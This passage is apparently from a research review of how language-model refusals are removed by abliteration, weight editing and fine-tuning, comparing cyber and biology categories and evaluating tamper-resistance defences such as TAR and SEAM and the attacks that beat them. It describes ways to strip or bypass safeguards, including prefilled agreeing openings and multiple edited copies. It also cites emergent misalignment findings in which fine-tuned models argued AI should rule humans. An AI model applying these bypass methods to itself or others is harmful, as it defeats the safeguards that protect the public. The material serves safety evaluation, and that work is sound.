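The choice of test requests has changed the conclusions of other work on abliteration too. *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (Young, 2026) removed refusals in general from older and newer releases of the same model families. In the Gemma pair, the newer model kept more refusals than the older one after standard abliteration. This difference came entirely from a set of requests for malicious code, and the newer model kept fewer refusals than the older one on public test sets.

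### How distinct cyber refusals are

Hadetskyi and colleagues also examined the internals of five of the models to see why cyber refusals might be removable separately from the others. They calculated a refusal direction for each category in their own set and compared the directions using cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. Cyber was the most distinct category, with similarities of 0.56 to 0.70 to the other five. Illegal goods and violence were the most alike, at 0.94.

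The cosine similarity between two refusal directions determines how much of one remains after an edit erases the other. If the directions are arrows of length 1 with cosine similarity *c*, the part of the second that lies along the first has length *c*. Erasing the first direction removes that part and leaves the perpendicular part, which has length √(1 − *c*²) by Pythagoras' theorem.

| Pair of directions | Cosine similarity | Angle | Length left after erasing one |
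|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber and the least similar category | 0.56 | 56° | 0.83 |
| Cyber and the most similar category | 0.70 | 46° | 0.71 |
| Illegal goods and violence | 0.94 | 20° | 0.34 |

Erasing the cyber direction would leave each of the other directions with 71% to 83% of its length. Erasing the illegal-goods direction would leave the violence direction with only 34%. If length were all that mattered, cyber would be the best candidate for selective removal among these six categories, and an edit aimed at illegal goods would probably also weaken refusals about violence.

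But a model's behaviour doesn't necessarily change in proportion to length. If a model refuses whenever its activity along some direction exceeds a threshold, a 29% reduction could leave the refusal rate at 100% or cut it sharply, depending on how many requests were close to the threshold.

The angles between refusal directions are a poor guide to what an edit will do. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* reports refusal directions with typical similarities of 0.4 to 0.6, so they were mostly further apart than cyber was from the other categories in the 24-model experiment. Adding any of them still had almost the same effect, though the effects of erasing them varied more.

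The similarities are averages over five models, which do not include Kimi K2, and they come from the set without a biological category, so none of them compares cyber with biology. The researchers classed two of the five models as resistant to the cyber edit, and only one was in the most susceptible group. If the cyber direction was similarly distinct in all five, its distinctness was not enough to make the edit work. The most distinct categories on the benchmark set were cybercrime and copyright, which suggests that the distance between directions has more to do with subject matter than with the severity of the harm.

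### Differences between models

The effect of the edit varied widely between models. The researchers ranked the models by the largest fall in refusals the edit produced and sorted them into three groups. Refusals fell by 38.9 points in Qwen3-8B but only 1.4 in Qwen3-14B, although the two models belong to the same family and the larger is less than twice the size of the smaller. In Mistral Large, which has 123 billion weights, refusals did not fall at all. Kimi K2's fall in this ranking was 22.8 points, well below its cyber results on either test set, so the ranking and the headline result evidently use different measurements.

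Hadetskyi and colleagues conclude that susceptibility depends on the particular model, not its size. Their list of models mostly supports this.

| Number of weights | Highly susceptible | Partly susceptible | Resistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 10 billion | 7 | 1 | 0 |
| 10 billion to 100 billion | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| Over 100 billion | 2 | 2 | 3 |

Nearly all of the models with fewer than 10 billion weights were highly susceptible, compared with about a third of the larger ones. Above 10 billion, size predicted susceptibility poorly. The two largest models, DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, were both highly susceptible, and all five resistant models were smaller.

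The researchers found a stronger association with the method of safety training. Models trained with direct preference optimisation, which uses pairs of better and worse answers to the same request, lost a median of about 30 points. Models trained with group relative policy optimisation, in which the model makes several attempts at a request and learns from their relative scores, lost 5 to 8 points. The researchers suggest that the training method affects how complex a model's internal representation of refusal becomes.

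This could be an important clue for developers, but the evidence is weak. All the models in the second group belong to Alibaba's Qwen3 family, so the effect of the method cannot be separated from the effects of everything else Alibaba did. The group also includes Qwen3-8B, whose refusals fell by 38.9 points. Meta used the same broad combination of methods for all six of its models in the study, yet they were spread across all three groups. Google's Gemma models also shared a method, but refusals fell by about 48 points in the smallest and 13 in the largest. Mistral has not disclosed how it trained the two models that resisted completely.

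Architecture made only a small difference. Eight of the 15 dense models were highly susceptible, as were four of the nine mixture-of-experts models, including Kimi K2. The researchers had expected architecture to matter because mixture-of-experts models can spread refusal across many experts.

Resistance to the selective removal of cyber refusals does not make a model safe. Hadetskyi and colleagues note that other methods can remove these refusals from models such as Mistral Large, but they remove refusals in every other category too. They suggest that some resistant models may lack a representation of cyber harm developed enough for a narrow edit to find. A security company working with one of these models would have to choose between keeping the cyber refusals and removing all refusals, and might well remove them all.

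Reblitz-Richardson also found that the effect of erasing a refusal direction varies. In one model, erasing it at a single point changed the decision on about half of the requests. The model refused 33 requests that it had previously answered and stopped refusing 17 others. Comparing overall refusal rates would hide most of these changes because they partly cancel out.

### What the phrase count misses

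All refusal rates in the 24-model study come from matching text patterns, which the researchers acknowledge may miss some refusals and misclassify borderline responses. A refusal that matches none of the patterns is counted as compliance, which exaggerates the effect of an edit. The method can also understate the effect, because a response that opens with a stock apology and then gives the forbidden content is counted as a refusal.

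Models often refuse without using a stock refusal phrase, and they also often give a warning and then comply. Quan and colleagues checked a list of 31 phrases against 94 known refusals and found that it missed 41. Reblitz-Richardson's model stopped refusing 17 requests, but each reply began "Certainly, however" and then steered away from the question. According to CTC Sentinel, Tech Against Terrorism graded nearly 2,500 responses from 27 models to requests related to terrorism. In 15% of them, the model warned about the danger and then supplied the content.

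Phrase counts may also be less reliable for edited models than for unmodified ones. Young cites a comparison of six unmodified models in which phrase matching and a GPT-4 judge differed by no more than 5.5 points. For edited models, Young found no consistent bias, but the two kinds of measurement differed by an average of 7 points per model. The gap was much larger for the edit by Khindkar and Povarova that mostly turned refusals into evasions.

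Kimi K2's cyber refusals fell from 100% to 7%, so an error of 7 points would still leave a large drop. The same error could easily change the conclusion about chemical and biological requests, where refusals fell by only 12 points. Some of the six responses that no longer matched a pattern may have been refusals worded differently, and some of the 44 counted as refusals may have contained a warning followed by an answer.

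An AI judge would have helped, although such judges also make mistakes. In *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026), a person labelled 100 responses, chosen to include difficult cases. When two AI judges gave the same label, it matched the person's 91% of the time. In seven of the eight disagreements, the judges labelled a response as a refusal and the person labelled it as compliance. For a category as small as 50 requests, experts could read every response.

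The refusal rates also don't show whether the edited Kimi K2 is better at attacking computers. In one experiment that Young cites, erasing a direction raised a model's rate of unsafe compliance from 10% to 47%, but its score on security tasks rose only from 0.46 to 0.50. Quan and colleagues found a similar gap in biology. Ten of their models refused nothing, but the share of responses that passed automated screening as plausible toxins ranged from zero to 24.4% across those models.

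The edit may also have changed behaviour unrelated to refusal. The researchers checked general ability with a single multiple-choice knowledge test, which would miss many such changes. *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel* (2026) compared ordinary and abliterated versions of two model families on a harmless decision task. The ordinary versions never refused in 10,800 decisions, so there were no refusals to remove. The abliterated versions were still more optimistic and used fewer words expressing uncertainty. They also sounded more confident in one family and less confident in the other. A security team relying on an edited model to judge whether an attack had worked would have reason to worry about such changes.

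### Commercial interest and replication

The researchers have a commercial interest in the result. Sorokin is the founder and chief executive of Cracken, a San Francisco company. It sells an unrestricted model for offensive security to enterprise customers under contract, according to The Next Web's *Cracken opens self-serve access to its AI-powered offensive cybersecurity platform*. A convincing demonstration that cyber refusals can be removed on their own would make such a product easier to defend. This interest is a reason to want someone else to repeat the experiment, though it does not make the measurements wrong. The paper does report the losses in other categories and the models in which the method failed.

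The researchers have sensibly withheld the edited weights, so outsiders cannot put their own biology questions to the altered Kimi K2. They have promised to release their code, evaluation framework and datasets when the paper is formally published. They tested only English requests, so a replication could also check whether the same refusals disappear in other languages.

No independent replication of the selective edit seems to have appeared by early December 2026. The nearest follow-up is Young's, which used 972 harmful requests and an AI judge to test ten models in five pairs of older and newer releases. Standard abliteration left the newer release in each pair with anywhere from 1 point fewer to 37 points more refusals than the older one. Young concluded that resistance depended on the pair, the method and the effort allowed, and that testing a single pair or using a single source of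 requests can lead to opposite conclusions. Hadetskyi and colleagues also found large differences between models. But Young removed refusals in general, without trying to spare any category, so the claim that cyber refusals can be removed largely on their own still depends on one edited model that only its makers have tested.

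## Fine-tuning experiments in cyber, biology and other categories

Hadetskyi and colleagues removed cyber refusals by editing weights directly. Fine-tuning a model on compliant answers can also remove them, but with less control, because it changes many weights at once in whatever way makes the example answers more likely. Training on hacking examples may therefore change how the model responds to other topics too.

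In most experiments, fine-tuned models have also refused less often on subjects outside the training examples. However, researchers have rarely trained a model on one dangerous subject and tested it on another, so there is little direct evidence about cyber and biology.

### Harmful training on code and on other subjects

*Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* (Tian, Li and colleagues, November 2026) compared three sets of harmful training examples, each containing 300 requests with compliant answers. Two sets were about cyberattacks and malicious code, and the third covered harmful requests in general. The researchers fine-tuned a separate copy of Qwen2.5-Coder, a programming model with 7 billion weights, on each set, then tested all three copies on requests for malicious code. An AI judge graded the responses for harm from 1 to 5, and the researchers counted grades of 3 and above as harmful.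 They checked a random half of the judge's decisions by hand and agreed with all of them.

All three sets weakened the model's refusals of malicious-code requests. The general set weakened them most on each of the three collections of test requests.

| Collection of malicious-code requests | Harmful answers before training (%) | After training on the general set (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 178 requests | 25.8 | 97.2 |
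| 198 requests | 8.1 | 98.5 |
| 215 requests | 30.7 | 91.6 |

The general examples weakened code refusals more than the code examples did, perhaps because a mixture of subjects teaches a model to comply in general, while examples from one field teach it something narrower. But the general set may also have included some requests about hacking, or its answers may have been more effective training material for reasons unrelated to their subject. The comparison used only one set of general examples and one model, so it cannot separate these explanations.

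The experiment shows that training on general harm affects code refusals, but it does not test the reverse. Tian and colleagues had two copies that were trained on cyber examples, but they tested both only on code. Testing those copies on biology would have come close to answering whether removing cyber refusals weakens biology refusals.

They did measure other side effects of the general set, in five models with 3 billion to 8 billion weights. Training raised the average rate of harmful answers from 52% to 95%. It also raised refusals of harmless requests from about 4% to 59%, in a test designed to detect excessive caution. The models answered most requests for malicious code but refused many harmless questions, as if their refusals no longer depended on whether a request was harmful.

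After the harmful training, the models' internal activity still differed between harmful and harmless cyber requests. In three of the models, the researchers trained simple classifiers to separate the two using this activity. The classifiers scored above 0.97 both before and after the harmful training, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Zhao and colleagues had also found that fine-tuning leaves the recognition of harm mostly intact.

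Tian and colleagues trained a copy of the programming model on one of the cyber sets, then gave it 110 harmful requests. In 83 cases, the model began to refuse and then supplied harmful content anyway. Measuring refusals by counting stock refusal phrases could therefore hide most of the effect of the training.

### Ordinary training

Refusals can also weaken when the training examples are harmless, as Qi and colleagues found in 2023. *Safeguard Fine-Tuned LLMs Through Pre- and Post-Tuning Model Merging* (Farn, Su and colleagues, December 2024) repeated this with newer models and four everyday tasks. It used the same 330 harmful requests in 11 categories as the 2023 study, but a different automated grader. The table gives the percentage of harmful answers.

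| Fine-tuned on | Llama 3 (8 billion weights) | Gemma 2 (2 billion) | Qwen2.5 (7 billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.2 | 0.0 | 9.1 |
| Reasoning problems | 12.4 | 0.5 | 17.9 |
| Medical conversations | 38.9 | 1.9 | 12.4 |
| Programming | 11.7 | 5.8 | 8.0 |
| Using software tools | 3.5 | 0.1 | 8.1 |

The damage depended on both the model and the task. Fine-tuning on medical conversations did by far the most damage to Llama 3, while programming did the most to Gemma 2. In Qwen2.5, fine-tuning on programming and tool use slightly reduced the number of harmful answers.

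Farn and colleagues broke the results down by category for the two tasks that had done the most damage, reasoning and medical conversations. Before training, Llama 3 gave harmful answers in only three categories: malware, political campaigning and privacy violations. After either task, harmful answers increased in all 11 categories. Malware, fraud and political campaigning rose most, even though the training examples had nothing to do with them. These three were also among the weakest categories in 2023, so their refusals may have been fragile to begin with.

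None of the 11 categories is biology, so the finding that refusals weakened in all of them does not cover biological weapons. *Unforgotten Safety* (2025) later found the same general weakening in Llama 2 and Mistral models after training on mathematics, sentiment classification and code, but did not break the results down by category.

Farn and colleagues also found that blending the fine-tuned model's weights with those of the original partly restored its safety. For Llama 3 after medical training, this cut harmful answers from 38.9% to 4.1% and kept the improvement in medical conversation, but some categories did not recover. A company that weakens refusals by accident could use this method, but it would not stop someone from removing them deliberately.

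### When compliance spreads

Training a model on harmless examples can weaken its refusals of harmful requests. *Safety Offset Learning* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) suggests that this depends on how the model would have responded to those examples before training. If it would have refused a harmless request because it sounded dangerous, training it to answer replaces a refusal with compliance. The model may learn to answer only that kind of request, or it may learn to refuse less in general.

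The researchers compared two sets of harmless examples that Llama 3.1 had initially refused at nearly the same rate, 94% and 91%. The requests in one set shared a superficial pattern, and the model could fit the examples by learning to disregard that pattern. The other set had no such pattern. The model complied with 5% of 520 harmful requests after training on the patterned set, and with 69% after training on the other. These figures come from counting refusal phrases, with one training run per set, but the counting method alone can't explain such a large difference.

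A security company that fine-tunes a model to stop refusing legitimate defensive work is replacing refusals with compliance in this way, even if all its examples are lawful and harmless. The effect might stay within cyber if the model learns that it should answer questions about computer security, but biology refusals could weaken too if it learns that alarming words are no reason to refuse. Wang and colleagues did not test which happens with security work.

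### Emergent misalignment

Fine-tuning can also spread bad behaviour while leaving many refusals in place. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming examples in which a user asked for ordinary code and the assistant supplied code with a security flaw, without mentioning the flaw. On eight selected questions unrelated to programming, about 20% of the fine-tuned model's answers were misaligned. Some recommended dangerous actions, and others argued that AI should rule over humans. The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to these questions. The researchers called this broad misbehaviour after narrow training "emergent misalignment".

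The copy of GPT-4o that Betley and colleagues fine-tuned on insecure code still refused many direct requests for harmful help. Another copy, which they fine-tuned to comply with harmful requests, accepted far more of them but was much less likely to express hostile views or volunteer dangerous advice. Training on insecure code therefore caused a different problem from the loss of refusals.

In emergent misalignment, a model's behaviour became worse on subjects far from its fine-tuning data while its refusals partly survived, so a refusal test would have missed much of the change. This does not fit a simple account of spillover, in which safety is a single quantity and lowering it in one category also lowers it somewhat in others. Similarly, a model fine-tuned for cyberattacks might keep all its biology refusals and still give deceptive or reckless answers in ordinary use.

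The broad misbehaviour did not appear in a control experiment where the answers contained the same insecure code but the user explained that it was for a class on computer security. This suggests that the spread depends partly on what the examples imply about the assistant's conduct, not only on their subject. Training a model on clearly authorised security work might therefore do less damage than training it on the same techniques used to commit a crime. Nobody seems to have tested whether giving a legitimate purpose in the training examples also protects refusals about biological weapons.

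Later work reproduced the effect in other models and with other kinds of training. *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (Turner, Soligo and colleagues, 2025) produced it in open-weight models with as few as half a billion weights by training them on bad medical, financial or sporting advice. Up to 40% of the answers were misaligned. OpenAI's *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) found it after training on incorrect advice in several fields, and linked it to internal features that resemble a malicious character. Training on a few hundred good examples restored normal behaviour. The original result was therefore probably not specific to GPT-4o or to code. However, these studies mainly measured answers to open-ended questions, so they provide little evidence about which categories of refusal survive.

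### Multiplying knowledge by compliance

The risk from lost refusals also depends on what the model knows. The research organisation FAR.AI has published software that removes an open-weight model's refusals and then measures both. Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, define a model's effective dangerous capability as

E = A × C

where *A* is its accuracy on multiple-choice questions about hazardous subjects and *C* is the share of openly dangerous requests it complies with. The safety gap is the increase in *E* when someone removes the model's refusals.

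Take an invented model that knows more about biology than about hacking.

| Invented model | Biology | Cyber |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| Compliance before removal | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| Compliance after removal | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Effective dangerous capability before | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| Effective dangerous capability after | 0.72 | 0.45 |
| Safety gap | 0.68 | 0.40 |

Compliance rises by similar amounts in the two subjects, 85 and 80 points. But the safety gap is much larger in biology because the model can provide more knowledge in that subject once it stops refusing.

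The product is a rough measure. Each multiple-choice question has four options, so a model with no relevant knowledge scores about 0.25 by guessing, and if it complies with every request, its effective dangerous capability is also about 0.25. Multiplying also assumes that knowledge and compliance are unrelated. If a model can correctly answer half of a set of dangerous requests and complies with half of them, the product is 0.25, but the true share of correct, compliant answers could be anything from 0, if it complies only with requests it can't answer correctly, to 0.5, if it complies only with those it can.

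Dombrowski and colleagues also acknowledge that the multiple-choice questions are themselves harmless. A model that does well on them may be worse at answering dangerous requests, in which case the product overstates the danger. Scores in different subjects are also hard to compare, since the biology questions may be easier than the cyber ones.

The researchers tested 11 Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 billion to 405 billion weights. To measure compliance, they had an AI model write 283 requests about biological weapons, 312 about chemical weapons and 516 about cyberattacks. They used an automated grader to judge the models' responses. The table shows three of the models before and after fine-tuning on 51 harmful examples. Each figure for effective dangerous capability is the published accuracy figure multiplied by the published compliance figure.

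| Model | Compliance: biology, chemistry, cyber (%) | Effective dangerous capability: biology, chemistry, cyber |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion weights, before | 0, 2, 1 | 0.00, 0.01, 0.00 |
| The same model, after | 73, 75, 80 | 0.53, 0.41, 0.35 |
| Llama 3.1, 405 billion weights, before | 3, 6, 5 | 0.03, 0.04, 0.03 |
| The same model, after | 80, 86, 87 | 0.68, 0.64, 0.54 |
| Qwen2.5, 72 billion weights, before | 21, 20, 21 | 0.18, 0.13, 0.13 |
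| The same model, after | 92, 88, 94 | 0.77, 0.57, 0.58 |

Compliance rose steeply in all three subjects while accuracy hardly changed, so the training led the models to give answers using knowledge they already had. The larger Llama model had a larger safety gap than the smaller one in every subject, partly because it had more knowledge. Testing only the original Llama models would have shown almost no difference between them.

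The full results also show that biology refusals do not reliably outlast cyber refusals under general harmful training. After this training, 10 of the 11 models complied with a larger share of cyber requests than of biology requests, but the median difference was only 4 percentage points. In the exception, a Llama model with 3 billion weights, compliance was 20 points higher in biology. The 51 training examples included a request about biological agents, so the experiment did not test whether biology refusals survive training that excludes biology.

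Dombrowski and colleagues also fine-tuned the models on 50 examples of safe answers, many of which were refusals of harmful requests. Even this made several models much more likely to comply with harmful requests. The largest Llama model's compliance rate rose from 3% to 60% in biology, from 6% to 65% in chemistry and from 5% to 38% in cyber, the smallest increase of the three. But the pattern varied across the 11 models. Compliance was higher in cyber than in biology for four, higher in biology for five and equal for two. A company therefore cannot assume that accidental damage to a model's refusals will be confined to cyber, or even that it will be worst there.

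Fine-tuning also lowered the quality of answers to harmless trivia questions, typically by 10 to 30 points, which the product does not include. Larger models lost less. Weight editing removed refusals with almost no such loss. The models date from 2024, so their absolute scores are a poor guide to what current models know.

### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

Before OpenAI released gpt-oss in August 2025, its researchers tried to find out how dangerous a well-funded attacker could make it. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) assumes an attacker with technical expertise and computing time worth millions of dollars. The researchers used OpenAI's own training methods on gpt-oss-120b, the larger of the two models. In one round of training, they rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests, which brought its refusal rate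 close to 0% and preserved its general ability. They then tried to make the model as capable as possible in biology and, separately, in cyber.

The biology version improved substantially on many tests. Most of the gain came from removing refusals and training the model to search the web. The effect of refusals was clearest on long-form questions about the stages of creating a biological threat. The released model scored about 0% because it always refused, while the altered version scored above the human expert baseline of 20%. The altered version still fell short of experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures, a test the released model rarely refused.

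In cyber, the same approach achieved very little. After the researchers trained the model on exercises from hacking competitions, its score on professional-level exercises rose slightly, by an amount that could have been due to chance. In simulated networks, where a model has to carry out an attack over many steps, every version scored 0% without hints. Other methods, such as letting the model choose among several possible next steps, added at most 4 percentage points.

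Wallace and colleagues give two main reasons for the difference. The original model never refused the cyber tests, so there were no refusals to remove, and web searches seldom helped it solve the exercises. Most of its failures came from general mistakes, such as wasting time on slow commands or abandoning a promising approach too soon. The model probably never refused because a competition exercise is not an openly harmful request, so the lack of refusals does not show that gpt-oss would help with any cyberattack.

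The study therefore measured how much more capable each version became in its own field, but not whether fine-tuning in one field weakened refusals in another. For example, it doesn't report how often the cyber version refused biology requests, although the researchers had both the model and the tests.

OpenAI used the results to argue that releasing gpt-oss would add little risk. The biology version was about as capable as OpenAI's closed model o3 on a set of outside tests, and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek's R1 with web access. On most of OpenAI's own biology tests, some other open-weight model already matched or nearly matched the released gpt-oss. But the researchers had not fine-tuned the competing models, so they probably underestimated what an attacker could already do with them. They also warned that a series of releases, each only slightly more capable than the last, could add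 up to a serious danger.

The comparison is now out of date. In August 2025, every model that Wallace and colleagues had evaluated was clearly below the level of cyber capability that OpenAI calls High. A year later, OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) rated the closed model GPT-5.6 Sol as High. If the best open-weight models trail closed ones by four to seven months in cyber, as the British government estimated, those of late 2026 may be near that level too. Moonshot has also released stronger models to replace the Kimi K2 included in OpenAI's comparison. Cyber training added little to gpt-oss, but it may add more to a model that is better at long tasks, because poor performance on long tasks was much of what limited gpt-oss.

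### The missing experiment

No published study up to early December 2026 seems to have fine-tuned a model to remove only its cyber refusals and then measured biology refusals in the same model. The closest case is a commercial product, GPT-5.6-Cyber, which OpenAI introduced in August 2026 for approved security professionals. OpenAI trained this version of GPT-5.6 Sol to refuse certain risky cyber tasks less often and to perform better at some of them.

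On OpenAI's test of advanced cyber requests, GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% with the company's external filters on and 2.0% with the filters relaxed for approved defenders. GPT-5.6-Cyber, which had further training, completed 95.0%. Relaxing the filters made almost no difference, so the main obstacle on these requests was the refusals in the weights, and the further training removed nearly all of them. These figures measure only whether the models complied with the requests.

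OpenAI's announcement gives no refusal rates for biology or any other subject outside cyber, though the company promised further evaluations in a later document. GPT-5.6-Cyber may have kept all its biology refusals, particularly if OpenAI trained it on examples of them, but the announcement does not describe the training in enough detail to tell. The weights are also closed, so outsiders cannot run the comparison with their own training.

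A proper experiment would fine-tune at least two copies of one open-weight model. One copy would learn to comply with cyber requests from examples that contain nothing about biology. The other would receive the same amount of ordinary programming training, to show how much damage any fine-tuning does. The experimenters would test both copies on cyber and biology at several points during training, because the amount of training may matter as much as the strength of a weight edit does. A third copy could learn from the cyber examples mixed with refusals of biology requests, which is what a careful security company would probably do.

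Much of what is needed to test this already exists. FAR.AI's software accepts other training examples and measures biology, chemistry and cyber separately. Its 283 biology requests would also measure the refusal rate more precisely than the 50 chemical and biological requests in the Kimi K2 experiment. At a refusal rate of 90%, the 95% margin of error would be about 3.5 percentage points with 283 requests, compared with more than 8 with 50. For the closed model, OpenAI could answer much of the question by publishing the biology refusal rates of both GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6-Cyber.

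## Tests of refusals trained to resist removal

Fine-tuning and weight editing easily remove ordinary refusals, so researchers have tried to train refusals that are harder to remove. They use the term tamper resistance for how much effort it takes to undo a safeguard by altering the weights. If the training worked, a developer could protect the refusals that matter most, such as those about biological weapons, and worry less about the others.

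In independent tests, no defence has yet both withstood a determined attempt to remove it and left the model useful. Few of these tests have compared harm categories. In those that did, hardening a model's refusals on biology weakened its refusals on other subjects, and a newer model's apparent resistance came from a single category.

### How TAR and SEAM work

TAR (Tampering Attack Resistance) simulates attacks during training. The training program repeatedly copies the model, briefly fine-tunes the copy on harmful examples and measures how readily the copy then gives harmful answers. It uses the result to adjust the original model's weights so that the next attacked copy will be less harmful. Ordinary refusal training tries to reduce harmful behaviour in the model as it stands, whereas TAR tries to reduce the average harmful behaviour after simulated attacks. TAR also penalizes changes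 in how the model handles harmless text.

SEAM doesn't try to stop harmful fine-tuning. It tries to make such training ruin the model. Fine-tuning works by calculating a gradient, a list of numbers showing how the error on the example answers changes as each weight increases, and then moving the weights a small step the opposite way. Let *g* be the gradient for harmful answers, *h* the gradient for harmless answers, φ the angle between them and η the size of the step. One step of harmful fine-tuning changes the error on harmless answers by approximately

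−η × |*g*| × |*h*| × cos φ

If the cosine is positive, training the model on harmful answers also improves its harmless ones. SEAM trains the model to make the cosine negative, so that each step towards harmful answers increases the error on harmless ones. Someone who keeps training on harmful answers should end up with a model that complies with every request but answers poorly.

Both defences assume that the attacker will fine-tune the model. Weight editing does not follow the gradient, so SEAM's formula gives no reason to expect protection against it.

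### Early claims about TAR

TAR's developers mainly used it to suppress knowledge of weapons, and reported that the suppression withstood up to 5,000 steps of fine-tuning. In their study of durable safeguards, Qi and colleagues retested a Llama 3 model with 8 billion weights in which the developers had used TAR to suppress knowledge of biological weapons. The model initially answered about 25% of the biology questions in the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark correctly, no better than guessing.

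The developers had reported that two of three fine-tuning attacks failed completely and the third raised the score to about 45%. Qi and colleagues ran each attack five times, varying only the randomness in training. The best run of every attack scored above 60%, close to the unhardened model, and an attacker can repeat a failed attack and keep the best result. The developers' figures were within the range of the new ones, so they had reported their results accurately.

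Averaging also made TAR look stronger. The developers reported a mean over 28 attacks, 20 of which were variations on one approach with the same training data. They had found that two of the 28, which used a form of fine-tuning that needs less computation, largely broke the defence. An attacker needs only one method that works, but those two attacks made up only 7% of the average.

Qi and colleagues suggest that developers state exactly what a safeguard can withstand, as the makers of safes do. One common rating certifies that a safe will resist an expert with ordinary burglary tools for 15 minutes. Papers on model safeguards often report that they withstand thousands or tens of thousands of steps of fine-tuning, but Casper and colleagues found that the best result in outside testing was several hundred steps.

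The retest also showed that the defence had spillover effects. The table gives results for the original model and two successive versions with hardened biology refusals.

| Test (%) | Original | First hardened version | Second hardened version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers, first general test set | 22.2 | 58.3 | 32.2 |
| Harmful answers, second general test set | 4.3 | 29.9 | 18.8 |
| Correct answers to school mathematics problems | 74.4 | 1.5 | 4.8 |

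Hardening the model in biology made it more compliant with harmful requests in general. Qi and colleagues suggest that the extra training may have made the model forget some of its earlier refusal training. The second version also often responded with nonsense to harmless questions such as "What is microbiology?" A developer who hardened and tested only one category would have missed these effects.

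### Attacks that need no fine-tuning

In *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026) tested TAR and SEAM against methods that neither was built to stop. They applied each defence to the refusals of the 8-billion-weight Llama 3.1 model, then tried abliteration and a simpler method, which begins the model's answer for it with a few words of agreement. A separate AI model judged whether the responses to three public sets of requests (A to C in the table) were harmful.

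| Test set and defence | No attack (%) | Supplied opening (%) | Abliteration (%) | Both (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, none | 13 | 20 | 85 | 86 |
| A, SEAM | 2 | 6 | 73 | 73 |
| A, TAR | 5 | 9 | 26 | 28 |
| B, none | 5 | 10 | 97 | 99 |
| B, SEAM | 0 | 7 | 96 | 88 |
| B, TAR | 4 | 13 | 62 | 43 |
| C, none | 7 | 11 | 97 | 98 |
| C, SEAM | 1 | 10 | 93 | 87 |
| C, TAR | 29 | 27 | 33 | 38 |

SEAM gave almost no protection against abliteration on sets B and C. TAR did much better, but it also lowered the model's score on a general knowledge test from 68% to 47.4%, while SEAM lowered it to 63%. Some of TAR's apparent resistance may therefore come from making the model worse at answering anything.

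The abliteration figures overstate how often a single edited model would answer harmful requests. Kuo and colleagues tried 96 variants of the edit and counted a request as answered if any variant gave a harmful response. One variant chosen at random succeeded on only 4% or 5% of requests against SEAM. But ten variants selected in advance, using separate requests, together succeeded on 70% to 96%. An attacker could keep ten edited copies and put each request to all of them, so SEAM makes the attack less convenient but does little to prevent it.

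The results for TAR on set C are also inconsistent. The main comparison gives a success rate of 33% for all 96 variants, while another part of the paper gives 52% for five random variants and 77% for all 96. Trying all 96 variants cannot succeed less often than trying five of them, so TAR probably protected the model less on set C than the main comparison suggests.

### Training against weight editing

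Kuo and colleagues also propose a defence that simulates abliteration during training, much as TAR simulates fine-tuning. They report that it reduces the success of abliteration, the supplied opening and the two combined by 10% to 20% overall. They compared it with the other defences on the 8-billion-weight Llama, using requests from set A.

| Defence | Success of fine-tuning (%) | Success of abliteration (%) |
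|---|---|---|
| None | 76.6 | 99 |
| SEAM | 73.4 | 98 |
| TAR | 50.4 | 83 |
| Remedy alone | 76.8 | 65 |
| SEAM and remedy | 73.6 | 78 |
| TAR and remedy | 43.0 | 67 |

On its own, the remedy reduced the success of abliteration by 34 percentage points but did not protect against fine-tuning. It reduced the success of abliteration by 20 points when added to SEAM and by 16 when added to TAR. Even the best combination failed on two-thirds of requests after abliteration. In a small Gemma model, the remedy also raised refusals of harmless requests from 0% to 11%.

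Young reviews several defences that other researchers designed specifically against abliteration. One spreads the refusal over more of the response and reportedly limits the fall in refusals to at most 10 percentage points, compared with 70 to 80 in ordinary models. Another plants misleading refusal directions, which cut an attack's success rate on an 8-billion-weight Llama model from 88.7% to 18%. A third lets the attacker remove the refusals but trains the model to answer dangerous requests with convincing falsehoods. Young warns that defences built around a refusal direction may not help against methods that do not rely on finding one.

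### The 21-model study

In August 2026, reports circulated that researchers had removed the protections from 21 open-weight models. The reports trace back to *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), which presents a common test for comparing defences. Of the 21 models, eight are base models, which have had only pretraining; eight are the finished versions of these; and five are copies of one Llama 3 model that other researchers had hardened in different ways, including with TAR. All have 8 billion weights or fewer.

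The researchers attacked each model in nine ways. Six involved fine-tuning on harmful examples, two involved fine-tuning on harmless text, and the ninth manipulated the model's numerical input without changing its weights. For each kind of fine-tuning, they tried 40 settings and kept the most harmful result that lowered the model's general ability by no more than a tenth. Without this limit, an attack can produce a model that agrees to everything but can no longer help. One Qwen3 model's score on a test of general ability fell from 59% to 18% when the limit was not applied.

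An AI judge scored the responses from 0 to 1 for willingness, detail and persuasiveness. Every model scored above 0.74 under at least one attack. Undefended models with 7 or 8 billion weights reached 0.86 to 0.90, and in a smaller experiment a 70-billion-weight Llama reached 0.93. TAR lowered the highest score by 0.12, but even before the attacks the hardened model scored only 18% on the general test, compared with about 45% for the original.

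Hossain and colleagues also tested seven defences on three models. None withstood the full set of attacks while preserving the model's abilities. Some helped against milder fine-tuning, in which only 2% of the examples were harmful. After the researchers tuned one defence for this situation, the score of an attacked Qwen3 model fell from 0.56 to 0.07, but the same defence helped much less in a Llama model. Such defences might therefore help companies avoid weakening refusals by accident, even if they don't stop people from removing refusals deliberately.

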